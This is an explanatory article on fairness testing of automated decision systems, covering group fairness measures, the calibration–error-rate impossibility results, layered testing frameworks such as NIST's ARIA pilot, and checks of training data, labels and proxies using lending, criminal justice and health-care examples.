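# Layered fairness testing of automated decision systems across deployment contexts

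## Automated decision systems and the measures used to test them

An automated decision system consists of software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, and the procedure around that software. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to flag claims for investigation, banks to score borrowers, and police forces to match faces. The software may be anything from a checklist to a large neural network. A fairness test compares how a system treats different protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts discrimination.

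Few of these systems make decisions on their own. *The Rules of the City of New York*, which set out how to audit hiring software for bias, cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output (a score, tag, recommendation or ranking), gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a recruiter gives a score and an interview equal weight, the rules do not cover the tool, although the score still affects who gets the job.

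### From application to outcome

Mortgage lending, the running example in the textbook chapter *Fairness*, shows how automated decision systems are usually used. An applicant reports their income, debts, past payments and home value. A model, which is a formula fitted by a computer to the records of earlier borrowers, turns those details into a score, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The bank sets a cut-off, and the system recommends approval for everyone who scores above it. A loan officer may then accept or override the recommendation. The bank can check the score against the outcome only years later, once the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and it can never do so for applicants it turned away.

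Groups can be treated differently at any of these steps. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Testing discrimination in practice* that real decisions are rarely a single event. Hiring, for example, includes sourcing, screening, interviewing, selection and evaluation, each with its own parts. A test of the model's scores therefore covers only part of the process.

### The deployment context

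The same model can also behave differently depending on its deployment context, the setting in which it is used. This context has seven parts: the population the model scores, the place, the period, the task, the cut-off, the deploying organisation and the surrounding workflow. A lender changes the population when it starts to serve first-time buyers. A recession changes the period, and with it the share of borrowers who repay. Two banks may buy the same model from one vendor but set different cut-offs, or one bank may have an officer read every rejection while the other sends rejections automatically.

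Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied instruments that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. When a court uses the score in sentencing, a high score can lead to a stricter penalty. US federal courts use a different instrument to direct risk-reduction efforts after conviction, and in that setting a high score may be closer to a benefit. Wrongly scoring a person as high risk therefore harms them in sentencing but may help them when the score is used to direct risk-reduction efforts.

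### The measures, on one table

Suppose a bank uses a model to score 2,000 applicants from two groups, without telling the model which group each applicant belongs to. The figures below are invented, and they assume we know whether each applicant would repay, which no real bank knows.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom repay | Group B applicants | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 405 | 300 | 270 |
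| 0.5 | 350 | 175 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 300 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 500 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the system predicts. Here it is 60% in group A and 50% in group B. The bank can choose a strict cut-off, which approves only applicants who score 0.9, or a lenient one, which also approves those who score 0.5.

The simplest measures ignore repayment and count approvals:

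selection rate = people approved ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule sets a bar for the impact ratio at 0.8. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that polices discrimination at work, publishes it in guidelines that date from 1978: a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, and a ratio above it generally does not. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, for small samples and for smaller gaps that are still significant, and their legal force is in dispute, since a Justice Department opinion cited by OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, called them unlawful in June 2026. Demographic parity is the stricter demand that the selection rates be equal, so that the impact ratio is exactly 1:

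Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B)

Other measures compare approvals with what people went on to do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds, which requires two rates to match across groups:

true positive rate = repayers approved ÷ all repayers

false positive rate = defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters

Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, requires only that true positive rates match across groups. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

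Calibration starts from the score and looks forward. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every value s, the same share of each group turns out to have the property:

Pr(repays | score s, group A) = Pr(repays | score s, group B)

The stricter form also requires that share to equal the score. The scores in the table meet both conditions. In each group, exactly 90% of the applicants who score 0.9 repay, and the other two scores also match their repayment rates. Predictive parity is the corresponding condition at a cut-off. It requires the predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, to be the same in both groups.

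| Measure | Strict, group A | Strict, group B | Lenient, group A | Lenient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.875 |
| True positive rate | 67.5% | 54% | 96.7% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 11.3% | 6% | 55% | 46% |
| Predictive value | 90% | 90% | 72.5% | 67.1% |

The bank fails the four-fifths rule with the strict cut-off but passes with the lenient one, even though the model and the applicants are the same. Predictive parity, by contrast, holds only at the strict cut-off, which illustrates Chouldechova's point that a well-calibrated score can still lack predictive parity at a particular cut-off. Neither cut-off achieves demographic parity or equalised odds.

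Auditors sometimes have scores but no cut-off. In that case, New York City bases the impact ratio on the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the table the median score is 0.5, so only the applicants who score 0.9 count, and the ratio is 0.67 whichever cut-off the bank later chooses. This is below the 0.8 threshold and would indicate adverse impact at the lenient bank, even though the ratio based on its actual approvals is not below the threshold.

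### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial instrument that US courts use to score defendants. ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, its developer, responded that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. She also showed that, given the base rates in those records, the two findings had to occur together.

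The reason takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the predictive value. In lending terms, approved repayers make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV approved defaulters. Dividing by the share of the group that defaults, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

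If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a system that never approves a defaulter. At the strict cut-off in the table, the formula gives 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.675 = 0.1125 for group A and 1 × 1/9 × 0.54 = 0.06 for group B, matching the direct count. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

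Moving the cut-off does not remove the gap in error rates between groups. ProPublica set the cut-off for high risk at a score of 4 out of 10, which critics thought too low, but the error rates were still far apart at the 7 they preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no cut-off at all. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the property. Let x be the average score of those who lack the property and y the average score of those who have it, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Per head of each group, then:

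(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that prediction is perfect. Calibration and equal average scores therefore cannot both hold unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the table, repayers' scores average 0.76 in group A and 0.69 in group B, while defaulters' scores average 0.37 and 0.31. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to an algorithm.

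A bank can equalise error rates between groups by giving up calibration or predictive parity. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this after a model is built, by applying different cut-offs to different groups, with some random selection if needed. The strict bank, for example, approves 67.5% of group A's repayers and 54% of group B's. To close that gap, it could approve 135 of the 400 group B applicants who score 0.5, chosen by lot, while still rejecting all 350 group A applicants with the same score. Equal opportunity then holds, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.97. But the expected default rate among approved group B borrowers rises from 10% to about 22%, while group A's stays at 10%. Group B's false positive rate also rises to 19.5%, above group A's, so equalised odds still fails.

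### Choosing a measure

Mathematics alone cannot determine which equality matters most, since that depends on the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues argue for calibration because people act on scores. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 70% in the other, a loan officer would have a reason to treat the two groups differently. The argument for equal error rates is that a defendant who will not reoffend does not deserve a higher risk of being wrongly labeled because of their group.

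Chouldechova thought demographic parity suited employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but was hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Hardt and colleagues objected to it in general, because a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched, and because it rules out a perfect predictor wherever base rates differ. In the table, a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would have an impact ratio of 0.83. If group B's base rate had been 45%, the ratio would have been 0.75, and the same bank would have failed the four-fifths rule.

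This objection carries less weight for anyone who thinks the base rates reflect injustice. US banks long refused loans or charged more in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and the wealth gap it helped create now leads to a gap in ability to repay. *Fairness* contrasts two responses, and no calculation on the bank's records can determine which is right. One is that the bank should lend on present ability to repay, whatever the group totals. The other is that it should accept somewhat riskier loans to people from the disadvantaged group to make access to credit more equal.

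Estimates that Chouldechova cites treat missing a future reoffender as between 2.6 and 15 or more times as serious as a false alarm. A court that accepts the upper figure will choose a low cut-off and raise many false alarms, which makes it important to check how they are distributed across groups. For a lender, the true positive rate seems the most important measure because it shows how many creditworthy people the bank turned away. Barocas and colleagues argue in *Testing discrimination in practice* that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test should not count as proof that a system is fair.

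### Like cases and group outcomes

All the measures so far compare groups. Testers can also check whether the system treats two similar people differently because of their group. The US legal term for this is disparate treatment, as distinct from disparate impact, in which a procedure produces unequal results regardless of intent.

A matched-pair test checks for unequal treatment by comparing the outputs for two cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. *Testing discrimination in practice*, by Barocas and colleagues, describes a well-known example in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

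The two kinds of test can give very different results for the invented bank. Its original system does not use the applicant's group, so it would pass any matched-pair test that changed only the group, even at the strict cut-off, where its impact ratio is 0.67. After the adjustment for equal opportunity, the ratio is 0.97, but the system fails a matched-pair test because an applicant who scores 0.5 has a 34% chance of approval in group B and no chance in group A.

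Hiding group membership from a model does not guarantee equal treatment, because other details can stand in for it. A mortgage model may infer race from an address, and a matched-pair test that changes the name but keeps the address will not detect this. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés also held the neighbourhood constant, and Barocas and colleagues conclude that the design probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks.

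The tests also need different evidence. A matched-pair test requires only that the tester can submit cases and see the system's decisions. An impact ratio requires records of real applicants and their groups. To test for equalised odds, the tester must also know what later happened to those applicants, including the ones the system turned down.

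## How testing is divided into layers

No single test covers a whole automated decision system, so testers split the work into layers. Each layer covers one level of testing, such as the data, the model, the whole decision process or the live results. There is no standard list of layers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has proposed an international standard on AI testing that would leave the choice of methods open because, NIST says, the methods are changing so fast. In August 2026 NIST also released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for each organisation to design its own assessment.

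Some researchers divide testing by the system's components or by the steps of building it. Others divide it by how close each test comes to real use. The choice affects which faults a tester is likely to find.

### Dividing by component or stage

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, treat unfairness the way software engineers treat any other defect. A fairness bug is an imperfection that leaves a system short of the fairness condition its developers adopted, and fairness testing is any activity that runs the software to reveal such a bug. They divide software that uses machine learning into five components, each of which can contain one:

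- the training data, meaning the past records from which the model learns
- the program, which prepares those records and controls how the computer fits the model to them
- the framework, a library of ready-made algorithms that the program calls on
- the model itself
- everything else, including data storage, the user interface and monitoring tools

This division helps with diagnosis. Suppose the model at the invented bank approves too few people from group B. The cause may be the old loan records, or it may be a line of code that discards every record with a missing income figure, if group B's records lack that figure more often. A tester who looks only at the model will see the same symptom in both cases.

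Programmers can also change a system's fairness without meaning to. In the work that Chen and colleagues survey, one team found that two common ways of shrinking a model to run on a phone amplified gender bias in software that classified hair colour. Another team found less bias in language models after a different kind of shrinking, and a third found no consistent pattern across systems that recognise facial expressions. Nobody seems able to predict the effect, so a bank that shrinks its model should test it again.

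A later version of the survey covers 100 papers collected up to mid-2023. Most of the techniques in these papers test models. Chen and colleagues found no fairness tests of frameworks or components outside machine learning.

Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, follow the steps of building and using a system instead of its finished parts. They took the idea from the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which splits communication between computers into seven levels so that engineers can set standards for each level separately. One fairness standard for every AI system is not practical, they argue, because what counts as fair depends on the use and the place. Most systems go through similar stages, however, and a standard for each stage might work. Their seven layers are:

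1. requirements, context and purpose
2. data collection and selection
3. data preparation
4. choice of algorithm
5. training
6. independent audit
7. usage

Each layer has a checklist. In the first, before handling any data, developers must explain how they decided how much bias to tolerate. In the third, they check whether cleaning the data would remove a large share of one group's records. In the seventh, they check when they last trained the model and whether the mix of groups in live use still matches the mix in the training data. Chen and colleagues would not count many of these checks as testing, because they involve reading documents and interviewing developers rather than running code.

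Agarwal and Agarwal's own case study is a good argument for including checklists. They examined a model that predicts loan repayment, built on a well-known set of German credit records but intended for users in an Asian country. The impact ratio for sex was 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. An overall fairness score, on which 1 is best, was 0.896 and rose to 0.914 after a correction for sex. But using the checklists for layers 1, 2 and 7, they found that the German records were old, that the intended users lived in different social and economic conditions, and that the data lacked some demographic details that should count as protected characteristics in the new setting. They concluded that the scores gave a misleading impression of fairness. They had no results for borrowers in the target country, so the case gives good reason to doubt that the model is fair there but does not measure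 a disparity.

### Dividing by closeness to real use

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) observe that whether a technical ability causes harm depends on who uses it and where. They wrote their framework for systems that generate text, images or sound, but thought it might suit other kinds of AI. It has three layers, each of which adds more of the surrounding context.

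The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including training data, outputs and filters. This includes most of Chen and colleagues' list. At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system, preferably in a real setting such as a hospital or police unit. They check whether it works in practice, for whom, and whether people rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only when very many people use a system.

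To test a résumé screener, an evaluator at the capability layer might compare its rankings of men and women. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator would check whether recruiters accept its low rankings more readily for one group than for another. At the systemic layer, the concern might be that hundreds of employers have bought the same screener, so an applicant it ranks low could be rejected by all of them.

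Weidinger and colleagues stress that the layers have no fixed order and that evaluators can work on all of them at the same time. But of the published safety evaluations of generative systems that the team collected in 2023, 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). The count is three years old and does not cover hiring or lending software, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that most fairness tests examine models. A likely reason is that a researcher can test a model with a data set and a computer, whereas studying recruiters at work requires recruiters, an employer's permission and time.

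NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme also moves testing towards real use, but does so by changing who operates the system. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing that every application must go through. In model testing, testers use a fixed script of prompts to check whether the system does what its developers claim. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task.

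ARIA's testers examine the complete application each time, so a poor result does not show which component caused it. The main trade-off between the two ways of dividing the work is that tests close to real use are better at showing that people get unequal results, while tests of components are better at explaining why. Suppose the bank's loan officers overturn approvals more often for group B than for group A. Chen and colleagues' five components do not include the officers. Agarwal and Agarwal's usage layer might catch the effect if the bank monitors final decisions and not just the model's output. A human interaction study or a field test would examine the officers directly. For the discarded income records, a test of the program can find the faulty line, while a field test would show only that group B receives fewer loans.

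### What the ARIA pilot found

NIST has tried its three levels on the same applications, which makes it possible to see how much the level affects the result. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots. NIST tested them in three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

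- In Pathfinder, the chatbot helps to plan a trip. The risk is that it confidently gives false information.
- In TV Spoilers, it discusses a series without giving away the plot. This stands in for guarding private or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits the user's diet. This stands in for worse performance for some groups of people.

The model-testing script for Meal Planner has eight prompts. The first is a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and later prompts include requests for versions to suit a vegetarian, a $50 budget, someone with nut allergies and a patient with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get the chatbot to give recipes with prohibited ingredients. Field testers used it to plan a meal around their own diets and preferences.

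Seven trained annotators then judged 508 dialogues from the three levels, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. NIST (2025) published example results for one application in each scenario.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
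| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. The table therefore does not show that C is riskier than A, but it does allow a rough comparison along each row. On the scripted test alone, application A would have looked almost free of risk, but its scores were three to four times as high once people used it. Application C had its worst score on the scripted test. A tester therefore could not have predicted the results at the other levels by adding a fixed margin to the model testing scores.

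Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts human testers' opinions in red teaming and field testing but not in model testing. Only five of the annotators' questions appear at all three levels. Averaging those five alone gives 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13 for application A, and 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84 for application C, so both keep the same pattern. Application B's scores become 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, which changes its pattern and makes red teaming the worst level. B's high field score came largely from the field testers, whose answers gave a score of 5.00, compared with 3.58 from the annotators. For A and C, the field testers saw less risk than the annotators did.

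There are other reasons for caution. The scripts were short, and C's included some awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so they may have been harder than ordinary use. Before a calibration step, annotators could not determine in 111 of 741 judgements whether a chatbot had broken its rules. NIST gives no margins of error, which it lists as future work, so a gap as small as the one between A's red teaming and field testing scores could be due to chance.

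The pilot's larger limitation for fairness testing is that it did not measure fairness between groups. The published scores cover only validity and reliability, roughly whether the output met the needs of the task. Schwartz and colleagues had planned to look for demographic differences among field testers, and *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) included harmful bias among its example dimensions for scoring. Meal Planner comes closest to the subject, but a chatbot that fails to account for a nut allergy does not necessarily treat women or older people worse. The chatbots also did not approve or reject anyone, so there were no selection rates to compare. The pilot supports the idea that results depend on the level of testing, but it does not estimate how much an impact ratio might change between levels.

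The design document allows for ARIA-style tests of predictive systems and of expert users. For a résumé screener, model testing could use stored applications, red teamers could pad résumés with keywords, and recruiters could use the tool on real vacancies in the field test. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### When every part passes

A system can be unfair even if every layer meets its own fairness requirements, contrary to what Agarwal and Agarwal claim. The invented bank with the strict cut-off could have accurate records, calibrated scores, one cut-off for everyone, and officers who follow every recommendation, whatever the applicant's group. Each part could then pass a reasonable test of its own, but the bank would still fail the four-fifths rule because the cut-off and the spread of scores combine to produce a disparity. Small gaps at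 successive stages can also compound into a large one.

Weidinger and colleagues take a more general version of this objection from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each component for ways it could fail, and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues call this approach "not fit for purpose" where people and software interact freely. A component can even cause harm while working as intended, as when a filter against toxic language removes a disproportionate amount of content from some groups.

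Dividing tests by how close they are to actual use can also turn testing into a checklist. The 2023 collection contained 83 evaluations of how generative systems represent people, but several of the discrimination benchmarks considered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, religion and disability. An auditor could tick off the capability layer without testing for most protected groups. Larry Marks, a compliance adviser, sees the same danger in how companies use official frameworks, and argues in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) that completing a process is not the same as understanding the evaluation.

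An application's overall ARIA score is its worst score at any level, not the average across levels, so a good result at one level cannot hide a bad one at another. Application C, for example, scores 6.30, where an average would have given it 4.16. But the overall score does not reflect harms that no level measured, which in the pilot included unequal treatment of groups.

Checklists are still useful. In the German credit case they pointed to possible problems that the fairness scores had missed, and a developer with a list is less likely to forget a stage. But passing each check separately does not show that the whole system is fair. A bank also needs to follow real applicants through to the final decision and compare the results for each group. If those results are unequal, good test results for the data and the model do not make up for that, although they do help to narrow down the cause.

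Five layers cover most of what needs testing in an automated decision system: the data, the model, the whole decision process, live use, and comparison across contexts. A tester can examine the data and the model as components before launch. Testing the whole decision process adds the cut-off and the staff, and testing in live use adds time and real consequences. Comparison across contexts covers the part of Weidinger and colleagues' systemic layer that concerns decisions about individuals. Independent audit does not need its own layer because it concerns who does the testing, and an auditor can work at any layer.

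| Layer | Question | Typical evidence | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and prediction target | Do the records, and the outcome the model learns to predict, represent each group fairly? | Training records, their sources and gaps, and the way people labelled them | What the model and its users do with the data |
| Model | Do scores, errors or outputs differ between groups, or between matched cases? | Stored cases with known outcomes; matched pairs | Staff decisions, and applicants unlike the test cases |
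| Whole decision process | Do groups get different results once the cut-off, staff and other steps have played their part? | Records from application to final decision; experiments with staff | People who never apply, and changes after the test |
| Live use | Do disparities appear or grow after launch? | Pilots, decision logs, appeals and later outcomes | How rejected applicants would have turned out, and harm done before anyone notices |
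| Across contexts | Does the result hold for each job, employer, place and population? | Separate results for each context, from several deployers where possible | Contexts with too few people to measure, and deployers that do not share data |

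## Testing the training data and the prediction target

The first layer of testing comes before anyone looks at a model's output. Each training record includes a label, the outcome the model learns to predict. At the invented bank, the label is whether the borrower repaid. Testers can check whether the records cover the people the system will serve and whether ordinary details reveal a person's group. They can also check whether the label measures what the organisation cares about and whether labels are missing for people the organisation turned away.

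### Who is in the records

The simplest check compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the system will serve. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, propose subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the records from the advantaged group's. If 80% of the bank's records come from group A and 20% from group B, the difference is 0.6. That difference would be fine if the town's applicants also divide 80 to 20, but not if they divide equally. For a hiring system, the comparison might be with the local labour force, as researchers did for a candidate pool in Barcelona. The check also requires data on people's group membership, which many organisations do not have.

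A poor match between the training data and the population a system is used on may matter less than people often assume. Ceccon and colleagues took seven public data sets, on subjects from income to chest X-rays, and deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping it in the test data. They measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates. In six of eight comparisons, deleting the whole group left the gap about the same or narrowed it. In the other two, both of which involved deleting women, the gap rose from 1 to 6 percentage points for chest X-rays and from 8 to 21 points for income. The result probably depends on the groups being similar enough that patterns learned from one also hold for the other.

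If the test data include only 20 borrowers from group B who repaid, one more wrongful refusal lowers that group's true positive rate by five percentage points. If the data contain too few records to measure errors for a group the system will serve, testers should stop and collect more.

### What the label records

Biased labels did more damage in the same experiments. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of women's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the income data, the gap rose from 8 to 21 points, as much as when they deleted all the women's records. Adding more records from a group does not help if the labels are wrong. With 20% of the favourable labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although all but one of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

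Some labels record past decisions instead of true outcomes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Other labels record an outcome that is close to the one that matters but not the same. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find welfare fraud, but its label was any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but tools such as COMPAS are trained to predict who will be arrested again. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes a person more likely to be rearrested, and a model that learns this will wrongly treat the person as more likely to offend.

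To check a label, the tester compares it with another measure of the same goal, separately for each group. The work should stop if people with the same label value differ by group in the outcome the organisation wants to predict. No full record exists of who has committed crimes, so *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests repeating the evaluation under different plausible assumptions about how arrests relate to offences. If the conclusion about fairness changes with the assumptions, the label cannot support it.

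### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), is the best-known check of this kind. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

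Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

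The researchers compared the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score. Their costs were nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Costs were similar despite this difference in health because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

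No test of accuracy against the cost label could have revealed this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. Among patients with a predicted cost of $8,000, White patients have four conditions and Black patients have five. Actual costs match predicted costs in both groups, so the score is calibrated. A better model would not help, because even a perfect forecast of cost would give the same score to a Black patient with five conditions and a White patient with four. A tester can detect the gap only by comparing the scores with a measure of health.

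Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much the bias affected selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients to be exchanged were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known in advance, so this increase does not measure the effect of a better prediction target, though people often cite it that way.

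Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
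| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the choice of target depends partly on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer had reasonable grounds for predicting cost, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and the rest of the industry also predicted it.

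Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same records and training process, so the label accounts for the improvement.

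### Outcomes nobody saw

Even if a bank chooses a good label, such as whether a loan was repaid, that label is missing for the applicants it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the missing labels affect error rates but not selection rates.

At the strict cut-off, the invented bank approves 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants, and 270 of them repay. Without knowing how the other 700 would have behaved, the bank knows only that group B's true positive rate is between 28% (270 ÷ 970, if all 700 would have repaid) and 100% (if none would have). For group A, the range is 42% to 100%. The real rates are 54% for group B and 67.5% for group A, but the bank's records are equally consistent with group B having the higher rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)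 sets out methods for working with such ranges.

Ignoring refused applicants can make a system look fairer than it is. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. The researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults to know every applicant's outcome, then compared models' predictions for applicants from poorer and richer regions. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparities for every method and overstated accuracy for some. Because the defaults were simulated, the experiment shows that this error can happen but not how large it is at a real bank.

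An audit of completed loans has the same weakness because it leaves out rejected applicants. A lender could turn away Black applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and show no bias in the loan data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) covers about 80,000 loans from a US online lender and finds lower profits on loans to Black borrowers. This might suggest that the lender was generous to the Black applicants it approved, but it doesn't show whether the lender rejected others unfairly.

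Testers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), researchers followed refused applicants' credit reports to see how they repaid other loans. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one. A common alternative is to predict how refused applicants would have behaved from approved applicants with similar details. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, list what this requires when the system will also serve a new population:

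- Among people with the same recorded details, those who were approved and those who were refused would have had the same outcomes on average.
- The same details predict the same outcomes in the new population.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.
- The new population does not contain kinds of people who were missing from the old one.

The data cannot confirm either of the first two conditions. If loan officers turned away people who seemed unreliable in person, refused applicants would be worse risks than their records suggest. A failure of the third condition is easier to spot. If the bank has never lent to people without a credit history, it has no basis for estimating their repayment, and testers should not report an error rate that includes them. They should also stop if the missing outcomes could reverse the comparison between groups, as they could at the invented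 bank.

### Details that reveal the group

A proxy is a detail that stands in for group membership, such as an address. Checking details one at a time can miss proxies that work only in combination, so Ceccon and colleagues train a separate model to predict the group from all the other details together. They score it by how often it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 50% is no better than guessing. The model scored 69% for race in the COMPAS records and 99.8% for sex in the chest X-rays.

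Strong proxies make biased labels more harmful, because a model can reproduce a penalty against a group only if it can tell who belongs to it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers added b points on average to men's scores and took the same number from women's, then trained models on the altered scores and the text of the applications, without stating anyone's gender. For this set-up they proved that:

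bias passed on = 2b × change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male

The change is the average effect of rewriting a female-sounding application as a male-sounding one. It was 0.91, so a model would pass on 91% of any bias in the labels. When b reached 2.5, the top 20% of applicants included almost no women.

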